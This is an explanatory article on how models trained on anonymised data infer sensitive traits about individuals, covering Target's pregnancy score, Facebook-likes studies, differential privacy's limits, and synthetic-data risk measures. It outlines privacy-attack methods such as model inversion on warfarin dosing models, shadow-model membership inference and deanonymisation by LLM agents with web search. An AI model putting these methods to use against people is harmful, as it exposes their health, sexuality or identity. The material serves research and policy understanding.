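# Harms from models trained on aggregate data and applied back to individuals

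## How can a model trained on anonymous data say something about one person?

A predictive model is a mathematical function, fitted to past cases, that takes some facts about a new case and estimates something unknown. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, insurers to estimate what a policyholder will cost, and advertisers to pick out likely buyers. Fitting a model, or "training" it, takes records about thousands or millions of people, and organisations often strip names and other identifying details from those records first. This protects the people in the records, but the organisation can still run the finished model on a named person, who may never have supplied any data, and act on the result.

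Anonymised data are records altered so that nobody can reasonably identify the people in them. Aggregate data are totals, averages or patterns that summarise many people, including the patterns inside a trained model. A contributor is a person whose record was used in training. A target is a person somebody applies the model to, whether or not that person was also a contributor. An inference is a conclusion about a target that combines known facts about them with patterns found in other people's data. Inferences matter most when they concern sensitive attributes, which are traits such as health, ethnicity, religion, sexuality or financial distress that people often have reason to keep private. Profiling is the automated processing of data about a person to evaluate or predict their traits or behaviour.

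### From collection to decision

In *Predictive privacy*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff (2021) splits the process into two phases, building the model and using it. One of his examples comes from 2012 press reports that some American retailers tried to identify pregnant customers to send them suitable advertising.

The retailers first tracked purchases over a long period through loyalty programmes and credit cards. Some customers eventually bought baby products, which showed that they had been pregnant in the preceding months. Each of these histories pairs ordinary facts (the customer's earlier purchases) with an answer (pregnant), and training a model requires such pairs.

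A retailer can remove names, card numbers and addresses before training with little effect on the model. The training algorithm has to link each shopper's early purchases to the same shopper's later ones, but it doesn't use the shopper's identity. It adjusts the model's internal numbers until the output for each set of ordinary facts is close to the known answer. The trained model is a function that turns D, the facts available about a person, into A, an estimate of something unknown about that person. The retailer can then delete the training data and keep only the model, a file of numbers that it can copy, sell or build into other software.

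The retailer runs the model on the recent purchases of a customer who hasn't disclosed the trait being predicted. These purchases serve as proxies, innocuous variables that can stand in for the trait because they correlate with it. The model outputs a score, usually the probability that the customer has the trait.

Mühlhoff sees the main ethical difficulty in the next step, when the retailer acts on the score. Strictly, the score describes the people who contributed data, giving the share of those who shopped this way who were pregnant. But the retailer must decide whether to send one customer an advertisement for baby clothes. Mühlhoff calls this leap from a statement about a population to a judgement about an individual the "prediction gap". He suggests that a system should be able to return "not predictable" and stop, whereas many systems act on the most likely outcome.

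Personal data enters twice, first from the people whose records train the model and later from the target, the person the model is applied to. Anonymisation affects only the training records. The retailer has to keep the target's purchases linked to the target to know where to send the advertisement. European regulators make the same distinction. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board considers whether anyone could extract data about the people whose records trained a supposedly anonymous model. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, still applies to personal data that an operator collects when using the model.

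Mastercard engineer Steve Flinter (2026) writes in *Meet Mastercard's new generative AI model* that the company removes all personal data from billions of card transactions and trains a model on them to predict future transactions. It plans to use the model in fraud detection, loyalty programmes and personalisation. Some of this helps cardholders. In Mastercard's experiments, the model was better than current ones at recognising that a rare and very expensive purchase, such as a wedding ring, was legitimate. But a fraud check or a personalised offer concerns a particular cardholder, so the anonymity of the training transactions does not affect what the company concludes about that customer.

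The people whose data trains a model can also be a small minority of those it is applied to. The website of Mühlhoff's *The Predictive Privacy Project* gives a hypothetical case in which 5% of Facebook's 2.8 billion users state their sexual orientation on their profiles. Facebook would then have both the "likes" and the stated orientation of 140 million people, which is ample data to train a model that guesses the orientation of everyone else, including those who deliberately left the field blank.

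### A worked example

Suppose a retailer holds anonymous purchase records for 1,000,000 shoppers that mark which ones have a certain illness. The illness affects 2%, or 20,000 people. One purchase pattern appears in 60% of the ill shoppers and 1% of the healthy ones.

| | Pattern | No pattern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 12,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Healthy | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
| Total | 21,800 | 978,200 | 1,000,000 |

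Now a new shopper arrives who is not among the million. Before looking at her basket, the retailer estimates a 2% chance that she has the illness. That estimate rises to 55% (12,000 out of 21,800) if her basket shows the pattern and falls to about 0.8% (8,000 out of 978,200) if it does not. Either way, the retailer has learned something about her without needing the name of anyone in the table.

The result also does not depend on any single contributor. Without one ill shopper who shows the pattern, the estimate would be 11,999 out of 21,799, which still rounds to 55%. Differential privacy formalises this insensitivity by mathematically guaranteeing that a result would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's record. An analysis with this guarantee can still produce an estimate of about 55%.

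The estimate is also wrong about many people. Of the 21,800 shoppers with the pattern, 45% are healthy, and 8,000 ill shoppers do not show the pattern. The share of healthy people among those with the pattern depends heavily on how common the illness is. If only 0.2% of shoppers had it and the pattern behaved as before, 1,200 ill and 9,980 healthy people would show the pattern, and the new shopper's chance of being ill would be about 11%. These figures also assume that she resembles the people in the table, and a model trained on one country's shoppers may fail on another's.

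Real shopping data can be much less informative than the invented pattern in the table. *Association Between Purchase of Over-the-Counter Medications and Ovarian Cancer Diagnosis* (Brewer, Hirst and colleagues, 2023) compared the loyalty-card histories of 153 British women with ovarian cancer, obtained with consent, with those of women without it. Purchases of pain and indigestion remedies rose among the women with cancer about eight months before diagnosis. Indigestion remedies alone separated the two groups with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.65 at best, against roughly 0.8 for the invented pattern. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so a coin toss gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The signal is real but far too weak to diagnose anyone, and the small sample leaves it uncertain. A follow-up, *Cancer loyalty card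 study-2 (CLOCS-2)*, aims to recruit 1,450 people with one of ten cancers and 1,450 without.

### Re-identification, memorisation and inference

Public discussion of anonymised data tends to focus on re-identification, in which someone works out who a supposedly anonymous record describes. In the best-known case, Netflix published film ratings by 500,000 subscribers in 2006. *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), describes how researchers matched some of these ratings with reviews on the Internet Movie Database and so uncovered the apparent political preferences of known users.

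Language models have made this kind of matching easier. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed directly identifying details from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn pages, then gave the profiles to AI agents with web search. The agents correctly named 67% of the users, and 90% of the names they offered were right. People who link their own LinkedIn page are easier to find than people who are trying to hide, so the 67% probably overstates the danger to a careful user.

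Memorisation is a different failure, in which a model retains particular contributors' records and reveals them. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical model that suggests tuberculosis for a 36-year-old. The suggestion is appropriate if the patient has weight loss and a cough, but not if the patient has high blood pressure and knee pain and the model suggests tuberculosis only because that patient's diagnosis was in the training data. Sometimes an attacker can learn something private just by finding out that a person's record was used. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) gives the example of a training set in which everybody has the same disease, so discovering that a person is in it reveals their diagnosis, even if the data contain no field for the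 disease.

Memorisation and inference can look alike, since both end with the model producing a fact about someone. One way to tell them apart is to compare people whose records were used in training with people whose records were not. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, did this with a model trained on the hospital records of 228,508 patients. For patients diagnosed with depression, they gave the model just enough of each patient's history to make it unique, left out the diagnosis, and had the model continue the record. Depression appeared in 16.4% of the continuations for patients in the training data and 16.8% for patients outside it, which was not a detectable difference. The predictions were also poor, because the model produced depression in 11% to 12% of continuations for patients without the diagnosis.

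The same researchers checked that they could detect memorisation where it existed. They attached a random label, A or B, to every patient's record, so that medical knowledge could not help in guessing it. A model deliberately overtrained on only 1,000 patients recovered those patients' labels almost perfectly but did no better than chance on other patients. The full-sized model showed only a faint trace of memorisation, with an AUC of 0.549 for patients in its training data.

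Re-identification and memorisation are failures of anonymisation, and better technique can reduce them. Inference does not depend on such a failure. In the shopper example, the records stay anonymous and the model memorises no one's record, yet the new shopper still gets her 55% estimate. *RAPID* (Templ, Thees and Müller, 2026) demonstrated this with synthetic data, which are invented records that imitate the statistics of an original file. A model trained only on the invented records predicted marital status in the original file with 82% accuracy. The original file was itself a realistic simulation based on a European income survey, and accuracy overstates a model's skill when one answer is common. The figure is therefore better evidence that patterns survive the replacement of every record than of how much an outsider would gain.

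### Being known, misjudged and treated differently

The shopper example shows several distinct ways an inference can harm its target. The 12,000 ill shoppers with the pattern may object that the retailer has good grounds to suspect an illness they may have told nobody about, or may not know they have. Mühlhoff, who coined the term "predictive privacy" for what such predictions violate, cites the philosopher Rima Basu's view that we can wrong people by what we believe about them, before anyone acts on the belief.

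The retailer wrongly infers that the 9,800 healthy shoppers with the pattern are ill. It also misses the 8,000 ill shoppers without it, who would lose out if the retailer used the pattern to offer medical help. A wrong guess about a person can still be personal data. In an ICO example, a third party infers from a £500,000 house price that the owner earns about £100,000, and that figure is the owner's personal data even if their real income is different.

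Better prediction reduces misjudgment but increases intrusion. With a perfect pattern, the retailer would misjudge nobody but would know the condition of all 20,000 ill shoppers. An operator who collects more data to answer complaints about inaccuracy therefore makes the intrusion worse.

A model's guess about a person can change how they are treated whether or not the guess is right, and even if nobody sees it. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which psychiatric patients volunteer anonymised voice recordings for research. The hospital uses them to train a model that detects signs of depression or anxiety, then passes the model to an insurer, which runs it on applicants who phone. The insurer may fold the result into a general risk score, so that the applicant pays more but no employee ever sees a predicted diagnosis. heise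 online's *AI models*, an interview with the same two researchers, mentions a company that already offers employers software to recognise depressed job applicants by their voice.

Different treatment need not be harmful. Brewer and colleagues want to use shopping records to get women to a doctor sooner, and a 55% chance of illness would be a good reason to offer a test. An insurer could use the same 55% to raise premiums for 12,000 ill people and 9,800 healthy ones. The arithmetic and the contributors' anonymity are the same in both cases, so whether a model helps or harms the person it is applied to depends on who has it and how they use its output.

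## What does anonymisation guarantee, and what does it leave open?

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a strict definition of disclosure, under which a published statistic discloses something about a person if it lets anybody determine a sensitive fact about them more accurately than would be possible without it. By that definition, the anonymous table in the shopper example discloses something about the new shopper, even though she does not appear in it, because it raises the retailer's estimate of her chance of illness from 2% to 55%. Computer scientists later restated Dalenius's idea as the goal that access to a database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not have learned without it.

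Anonymisation aims to stop people working out whose record is whose. One standard, k-anonymity, requires each person in a data set to share their identifying attributes, such as age, sex and postcode, with at least k − 1 others. A data set that meets this standard can still reveal sensitive information about the people in it. For example, it reveals a person's illness if everyone who shares their attributes has that illness.

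### Why no useful database can meet Dalenius's goal

Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that any useful database would let some possible observer learn something about a person that they could not have learned without it. In their example, a person's exact height is private. A database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities, and somebody already knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals little about her height on its own, but combined with the database it gives her exact height.

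The general proof constructs a clue of this kind for any secret. In the simplest version, the secret is a yes-or-no fact about a person, written as 1 or 0. The database publishes a count that nobody could have predicted, and the observer writes 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. The clue is whether this digit matches the secret. The clue alone reveals nothing about the secret, because the count was as likely to be odd as even, but an observer who also has the count can work out the secret.

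Real statistics are partly predictable, so Dwork and Naor measure how hard the published answers are to guess in advance. They use min-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability of the most likely set of answers. If the min-entropy is high enough, a standard cryptographic tool can turn the answers into a shorter, almost perfectly random string of digits that hides the secret. The construction still works when noise is added to the answers, because a "fuzzy" version of the tool recovers the same string from any answers close enough to the true ones. An observer with both the clue and the database then succeeds almost every time, while an observer with only the clue does barely better than someone guessing.

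Dwork and Naor concede that the observer in their proof is "arguably contrived", because whoever builds the observer's clue must already know both the secret and the data. The theorem shows that no such guarantee can hold against every observer, whatever they already know, but it leaves open how often ordinary releases cause harm. They attribute the impossibility to the requirement that the data be useful. Encryption can meet a standard much like Dalenius's because the recipient of a message holds a key that an eavesdropper lacks, whereas the honest analyst and the snoop see the same answers from a database.

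Ordinary clues are enough to cause a weaker form of the problem. The retailer's clue about the new shopper is her basket, which anyone at the till can see, and it gives only a probability.

### What differential privacy promises

Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, pointed out that Terry Gross loses her secret whether or not the database contains her record, so keeping her record out would not have protected her. Dwork therefore replaced the absolute goal with a comparison between two situations, one in which a person's record is in the data and one in which it is not. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if

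Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every pair of data sets D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and for every set S of possible results. The procedure has to include some randomness, such as adding a random number to a count before publishing it. In words, adding or removing any one person can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. The factor is about 1.11 for ε = 0.1 and 2.72 for ε = 1. At ε = 0 the results would not depend on the data at all, so they would be useless.

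For counts, Dwork's method adds noise from the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero. The average size of the noise is the most that one person can change the answer, divided by ε. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the average size is 1/ε. When each person falls into exactly one cell of a table, they can affect only that cell, so noise of this size in every cell protects the whole table.

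The retailer could publish its shopper table this way. The 55% estimate comes from two cells, which count the 12,000 ill and 9,800 healthy shoppers with the purchase pattern. The table below shows how far the noise moves the estimate on average, for the original million shoppers and for a sample of 10,000 with the same proportions.

| ε | e^ε | Average noise per count | Average shift in the 55%, 1,000,000 shoppers | Average shift in the 55%, 10,000 shoppers |
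|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 1 person | 0.0035 percentage points | 0.35 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 10 people | 0.035 percentage points | 3.5 percentage points |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 100 people | 0.35 percentage points | unusable |

With a million contributors, even a very strict guarantee leaves the estimate for the new shopper at about 55%. This is intended, because differential privacy is designed to hide what each contributor adds while preserving the patterns in their combined data.

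The noise distorts results more when the sample is small. In the smaller sample, only 120 ill and 98 healthy shoppers show the pattern, and noise averaging 100 people is large enough to obscure both counts. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, makes a related point about minorities within a data set. Relative to ordinary sampling error, the noise is ten times as large for a group of 100 people as for a group of 10,000.

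Differential privacy gives contributors protection that publishing only totals does not. *Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018), a primer for non-technical readers, gives an invented example. In March, a professor reports that 202 of a university's 3,005 freshmen come from families earning over $350,000 a year. In April, a colleague reports 201 out of 3,004. Anyone who reads both articles and knows that a student named John left in between can conclude that his parents earn more than $350,000, although both professors published only totals. Under differential privacy, the university's system might have given the first professor a count of 204 and the second 199, and the added noise would have hidden John's departure.

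Each further analysis of the same people weakens the protection, and the ε values add up. Two analyses at ε = 0.5 give a combined guarantee of ε = 1. A data holder therefore has to decide how much total ε to allow and which questions to use it on. Bell, Johnston and colleagues (2026) note in *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy* that large deployments, including the 2020 US Census, have ended up with high ε totals that are hard to interpret.

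The guarantee also applies to the procedure rather than the published number. Nissim and colleagues imagine a school that publishes a "representative" grade average of 3.5. If the school got that figure by taking the average of the alphabetically first student, it reveals that student's grades, but nobody can tell this from the figure alone.

### Harm from taking part and harm from the findings

Nissim and colleagues explain that differential privacy does not prevent every inference about a person. In one of their examples, Ellen knows that her friend John drinks several glasses of red wine with dinner. She reads that researchers have linked red wine to a type of cancer and concludes that John's risk is higher than average, which he may not know himself. She could have drawn the same conclusion if John had never taken part in the research, so a differentially private version of the study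 would not have stopped her.

Nissim and Wood (2017) give the example of Gertrude, a 65-year-old coffee drinker with a $100,000 life insurance policy. Someone of her age and sex has a 1% chance of dying in the next year, so the insurer charges her $1,000. She is thinking of joining a medical study but worries that it could raise her premium.

Suppose the researchers find that coffee drinkers like Gertrude have a 2% chance of dying. The insurer can then raise her premium from $1,000 to $2,000 whether or not she joined the study. If she joined, the published results might also reveal something about her own health and lead the insurer to charge much more. Differential privacy limits this added risk. Replacing Gertrude's record with a different one means removing one record and adding another, and each change can alter the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.01,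 the two changes together allow a factor of about 1.02. The insurer's estimate could therefore rise from 2% to at most about 2.04%, which would add at most about $40 to her $2,000 premium.

Nissim and colleagues argue that people like John cannot expect more than this, because nobody can stop other people from joining a study. They add that the findings often help the people they describe. For example, John could decide to drink less. Bell and colleagues are more concerned about this limitation, describing the use of population findings against individuals as a potentially serious privacy threat that differential privacy cannot prevent.

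The two groups agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether a person's situation without their own record in the data is the right standard of comparison. It is the right standard for someone deciding whether to join a study, because that is the choice they face. But the guarantee doesn't protect a target who contributed no data. Removing a record that was never in the data leaves the data unchanged, so the inequality holds for that person however much the results reveal about them.

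This gap matters when organisations buy or advertise privacy software. In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published advice on judging such products, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025). It gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person whose data appears in the database. The guidelines arrange a buyer's checks in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describe "privacy hazards", the common mistakes developers make when turning the mathematics into working systems. NIST describes differential privacy as measuring the risk to individuals "when their information appears in a dataset", so a product could pass every check and still produce a model that accurately predicts illness in people outside the dataset.

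### The warfarin study and the reply to it

Warfarin is a blood thinner whose safe dose varies between patients, partly because of their genes. Too little leaves a patient exposed to strokes, and too much causes bleeding. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) studied models that suggest a dose from a patient's genes and background. They showed that an attacker with such a model and some demographic information about a patient could predict the patient's genetic markers. They named the technique model inversion, because it runs a model backwards. A simple way to do this is to try each possible gene variant, see what dose the model suggests, and keep the variant that best fits the dose the patient actually takes.

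The researchers then built differentially private versions of the dosing models and tested them in simulated clinical trials. When ε was small enough to prevent the attack, the noise that hid the genes also made the dosing worse, and the simulated patients faced a higher risk of stroke, bleeding and death. This result is limited to simulations and to the models and privacy methods available in 2014.

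Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected that an attack of this kind exploits a fact about the population and reveals nothing special about the people in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) develops the objection with a hypothetical model whose training uncovers a strong correlation between people's visible traits and a genetic predisposition to a disease. Like the retailer's purchase pattern, the correlation also applies to people whose data nobody collected. The model's creator cannot prevent such inferences and still have an accurate model, however carefully they choose the training sample.

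Shokri and colleagues count as a leak only what a model reveals about its contributors beyond what it reveals about everybody else. They tested for such leaks by trying to infer whether a particular record had been in the training data. They trained "shadow" models on data they controlled, compared how these models behaved on records inside and outside their training data, and used the differences to train another model to spot contributors. Against models built from 10,000 retail transaction records, the attack had a median accuracy of 94% for Google's machine-learning service and 74% for Amazon's. On a Texas hospital data set it was right over 70% of the time. Differential privacy directly limits this kind of leak by limiting how much any one record can change the model.

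The objection explains the warfarin result well. The doctor's dose and the attacker's guess both depend on the link between genes and dose, so noise that hides the link from the attacker also hides it from the doctor. By the same reasoning, a better test is the comparison Stibbe and colleagues made between patients inside and outside the training data, because differential privacy is designed to reduce only the difference in results between these two groups.

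But an insurer that works out a patient's genotype can harm that patient even if it could do the same to someone whose data was not used to train the model. Shokri and colleagues put "privacy" in quotation marks when they discuss inferences about the population. Whether such an inference violates privacy is an ethical question that the mathematics does not settle.

### Relatives and other correlated records

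Differential privacy considers one record at a time, which can understate the risk to a contributor whose record resembles others in the same data. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, recount an example by the computer scientists Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala. In it, either Bob and 99 other patients in a medical database all have a disease, or none of them do. The hospital's count of cases is therefore 100 higher if Bob is ill. Random noise with an average size of ten, the right amount for ε = 0.1, hides a difference of one patient well but barely hides a difference of 100.

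Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, calculated how much protection remains under such correlations. Their measure, inferential privacy, limits how much a published result can change anyone's beliefs about a person. A procedure has inferential privacy ν if no result can multiply the odds an observer gives to a fact about the person by more than e^ν. When everyone's records are independent, ν equals ε, so differential privacy already provides this stronger-sounding guarantee.

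An observer can learn more about a person when other people's records always match hers. Suppose a database records whether each person carries a gene, and the identical twins Athena and Adina always match. Either both carry it or neither does, so moving from one case to the other changes two records. Each change can alter the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^ε, so an observer's odds about Athena can shift by up to e^(2ε). For n people who always match, the limit is e^(nε). With ε = 0.1, the limit for five relatives who always share a gene is e^0.5, or about 1.65. An observer who initially thought there was a 50% chance that one of them carried the gene could become 62% sure, compared with 52.5% if that person had no relatives in the data. For a hundred matching people the factor would be about 22,000, which offers no practical protection.

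Most correlations are weaker than this. Ghosh and Kleinberg add up how strongly the other records in the data bear on each person's record. If this total is at most 1 − δ for every person, the limit on inference, ν, is at most 2ε/δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, ν is at most 0.4, and the odds can shift by a factor of about 1.5. To guarantee ν = 0.1 for data with δ = 0.5, a regulator would have to require ε = 0.025, which would add four times as much noise to each count as ε = 0.1. As the total approaches 1, δ approaches zero and the bound becomes too large to be useful.

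Ghosh and Kleinberg found that when people's records tend to agree, adding Laplace noise to a total, one of the most common differentially private methods, leaks as much as any method with the same ε can. The worst case therefore doesn't require a contrived observer like the one in Dwork and Naor's proof.

Saeidian and colleagues also describe a defence against these examples that treats differential privacy as a claim about causes. A breach occurs only if including Bob's own record caused the inference about him. If the other 99 patients' records would have revealed his illness anyway, then on this view no breach occurred. The view is consistent, and it treats Bob's exposure through other patients the same way as the new shopper's exposure through a million strangers.

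### Definitions that try to limit inference

Other definitions limit different inferences. Kifer and Machanavajjhala's framework, Pufferfish, requires the data holder to list pairs of statements that an observer should not be able to tell apart, such as "Bob has diabetes" and "Bob does not have diabetes". The holder must also state its assumptions about the data by listing the probability distributions that might plausibly describe it, such as ones in which relatives share illnesses. Any published result must then be almost equally likely, within a factor of e^ε, under both statements in a pair, for every distribution on the list.

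Pufferfish can protect Bob's family as a unit, but this requires more noise. Its guarantee may fail if the true distribution is missing from the list of data distributions it is set up to cover. Adding distributions to the list reduces that risk but also reduces accuracy. Kifer and Machanavajjhala proved that no procedure can be both useful and private under every possible distribution, so the list must leave some out.

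Attribute privacy, a later offshoot of Pufferfish, protects properties of a whole data set or of the population behind it, such as the racial make-up of a company's customers. A retailer could in principle use it to protect the share of shoppers with the purchase pattern who are ill. The retailer would then have to add enough noise to hide the 55% figure itself, which would protect the new shopper but also prevent anybody from using the figure to offer her a medical test.

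Saeidian and colleagues propose a measure called pointwise maximal leakage, the most that a published result can raise an observer's chance of correctly guessing any feature of the data. To reconcile a limit on this leakage with Dwork and Naor's theorem, they separate features that are nearly certain to hold across the whole population from features specific to the actual data. A release may disclose the population-wide features but must hide the specific ones. The average height of Lithuanian women is a population-wide feature, so a release may include it even though someone with the right clue can use it to work out Terry Gross's height. When the data are very unpredictable, the measure can justify adding less noise than differential privacy would. But the data holder must make assumptions about where the data came from, and the measure does not protect the new shopper, because the link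 between shopping and illness is a population-wide feature.

Demographic coherence, proposed in 2025, is a weaker condition than differential privacy. It compares the predictions someone could make from a data release about people in the data with those they could make about similar people outside it, and treats a marked difference as a breach. Every differentially private release meets the condition, and so do some less noisy releases. The condition deliberately permits predictions that follow the general pattern for someone's demographic group.

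RAPID, the 2026 measure by Templ and colleagues, does count such predictions. It assesses a released file, such as synthetic data, by simulating an attacker who trains a model on the file and applies it to real people whose ordinary attributes the attacker knows. For each person, b is the share of the population with the same true answer, and g is the probability that the attacker's model gives to that answer. The person's score is

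r = (g − b) / (1 − b)

which is the fraction of the possible improvement over the base rate that the attacker achieved. In a population that is 60% healthy, a healthy person to whom the model gives an 85% chance of being healthy scores 0.625. By default RAPID flags everyone who scores above 0.3 and reports the share flagged. For numerical facts such as income, it flags predictions within 10% of the truth.

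Templ and colleagues tested RAPID on 32,561 records from US census data, with income above or below $50,000 as the sensitive attribute. They replaced the file with synthetic records and trained the attacker's model only on those. RAPID flagged about 72% of the real people. They attribute this to how well education, occupation and working hours predict income. Attackers could also use those relationships in any synthetic file that preserved them for research.

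However, the 72% is hard to interpret. In Templ and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 people, RAPID flagged 25% even when the links between people's traits had been reduced to noise, and 97% when the links were close to certain. The formula can also flag people about whom the attacker has learned very little. Applied to a file that reproduces the shopper table exactly, it would correctly flag the 12,000 ill shoppers with the pattern. It would also flag the 970,200 healthy shoppers without the pattern, because the model's confidence that they are healthy rises from 98% to 99.2%, which is 59% of the possible improvement. By this measure, 98% of shoppers would be at risk. Yet RAPID would not flag the 9,800 healthy shoppers whom the model marks as probably ill, because it counts only correct inferences.

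RAPID therefore works best for comparing versions of the same file, or for finding which groups and attributes an attacker could exploit most easily. It does not limit inference by itself. A data holder who finds the risk too high can merge categories, drop the most predictive attributes, add noise or generate the synthetic data again under stricter constraints. Each step removes information researchers might have wanted. Deleting the flagged records does not work, according to Templ and colleagues, because other records then become high-risk in the next assessment. Their remaining option is to restrict who may use the data, which leaves the patterns intact and relies on those users to use them well.

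## How well do models infer what people have not disclosed?

Researchers have measured how accurately models infer undisclosed traits from Facebook activity, friendships and written text. Accuracy varies a great deal by trait, and it often differs widely among the people covered by a single headline figure.

### Target's pregnancy score

The reports of retailers identifying pregnant customers trace back to a New York Times article about the American chain Target, *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012). Some customers had given Target their due dates when they joined its baby-shower registry. Andrew Pole, a Target statistician, studied how these women's shopping changed as the date approached. He found about 25 products, including unscented lotion and mineral supplements, that he could use together to give any shopper a pregnancy score and estimate her due date. He then scored every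 regular female shopper in Target's national database and got a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

Duhigg does not report how many of the shoppers Target identified as likely to be pregnant actually were. The often-quoted 87% chance of pregnancy comes from an example about a fictional shopper, which a Target employee made up to explain the system. Another employee told him about a father who complained that his teenage daughter was getting coupons for baby clothes, then learned that she was pregnant. Target told Duhigg that almost all of the reporting contained inaccurate information, but declined to identify the errors.

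Even if the father's story is true, it does not show that the model inferred his daughter's pregnancy. *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014) reports the doubts of Eric Siegel, who runs the conference where Pole had presented the work. Siegel pointed out that Target hid its baby advertisements among unrelated ones, so the mailing should not have caught a father's eye. In *Big Data* (Harford, 2014), the data analyst Kaiser Fung adds that nobody heard from the women who received the coupons and were not pregnant. Fung suspects that Target mixed in other offers because it knew many recipients would not be pregnant. The score could still have been profitable if it chose recipients only somewhat better than Target's previous methods did.

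### Facebook likes and the meaning of "88%"

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) published accuracy figures, which the Target story lacked, in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. Their 58,466 American volunteers had shared their Facebook likes through an app, along with profile details and, in many cases, psychological test results. The researchers compressed each person's likes into at most 100 numbers and used standard regression to predict each trait from them. They tested each model only on people who were not in its training data.

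They reported results for yes-or-no traits as AUC, the measure used in the ovarian cancer study, where random guessing scores 0.5. AUC was 0.95 for telling African Americans from white Americans, 0.88 for telling gay men from straight men, 0.85 for telling Democrats from Republicans, and 0.60 for whether a person's parents had separated before the person turned 21. Few of the useful likes were obviously related to the trait. For example, fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on popular likes that were only moderately informative, such as "Britney Spears".

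A University of Cambridge press release described the models as "88% accurate for determining male sexuality", and BBC's *Facebook 'likes' predict personality* repeated the figure. Both misread an AUC of 0.88, which means that, given one gay man and one straight man, the model correctly identifies which is which 88% of the time. A company or government looking at a single profile has no pair to compare, so the 88% doesn't measure how accurate its guess would be.

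In the study, 4.3% of the men were labelled gay based on their profiles. The table below applies an AUC of 0.88 to 10,000 men, of whom the same proportion, 430, are gay. It assumes that the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width.

| Rule | Men flagged | Flagged men who are gay | Gay men missed | All men classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the 430 highest scores | 430 | 170 (40%) | 260 | 95% |
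| Flag enough men to find 80% of gay men | about 2,290 | about 340 (15%) | about 90 | 80% |
| Flag nobody | 0 | none | 430 | 96% |

The rule that flags nobody has the highest accuracy, so accuracy is a poor measure when a trait is rare. AUC avoids that problem but does not measure how many people are wrongly flagged. Kosinski and colleagues warned that such predictions, even when incorrect, could threaten a person's freedom or life. The first rule would expose 260 straight men and 170 gay men to that danger.

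Two models with the same AUC can also differ in how well they pick out a few people with confidence. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether two podcast transcripts came from the same speaker. Two of the models had nearly identical AUCs, but at a threshold where only 1% of different-speaker pairs were wrongly matched, one model found more than twice as many true matches as the other.

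For traits measured on a scale, Kosinski and colleagues reported the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.75 for age, 0.39 for intelligence and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. For the personality trait of openness it was 0.43, close to the 0.50 correlation between people's scores when they took the same personality test twice. The two figures are close partly because the test was unreliable.

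A meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, cited in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 between digital traces and personality traits. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reported a correlation of 0.43 between predicted and actual income in a sample of 2,623 Americans. A correlation of 0.43 reduces the typical error by only about 10% compared with guessing the average income for everyone. That may be enough to choose who sees an advertisement, but it is a poor guide to what one person earns.

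### People who never joined the network

The model in Kosinski's study predicted people's traits from their own likes. A social network can also make predictions about people with no account, using the contact lists that its members upload. The resulting profile of a non-user is called a shadow profile.

*Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014) used data from Friendster, an early social network, to simulate inferring information about people who had not joined. The analysis split the users into members and "non-users", then assumed that 50%, 70% or 90% of the members had shared their contacts. It discarded everything the "non-users" had put on their own profiles, leaving only information about the members who knew them.

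Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, used a similar method to predict the sexual orientation and relationship status of non-users. Friendships carry information about both traits; straight women in the data, for example, were more likely to be friends with men. Predictions improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contacts, and each effect strengthened the other. Garcia notes in Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* that this does not mean social platforms are building profiles of non-users.

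### Language models and ordinary writing

To infer a trait, Target and Kosinski needed examples of people already known to have it or not. A large language model, trained on vast amounts of general text, can often infer traits without such examples. Anyone can paste in a stranger's posts and ask for the writer's age, home town or income.

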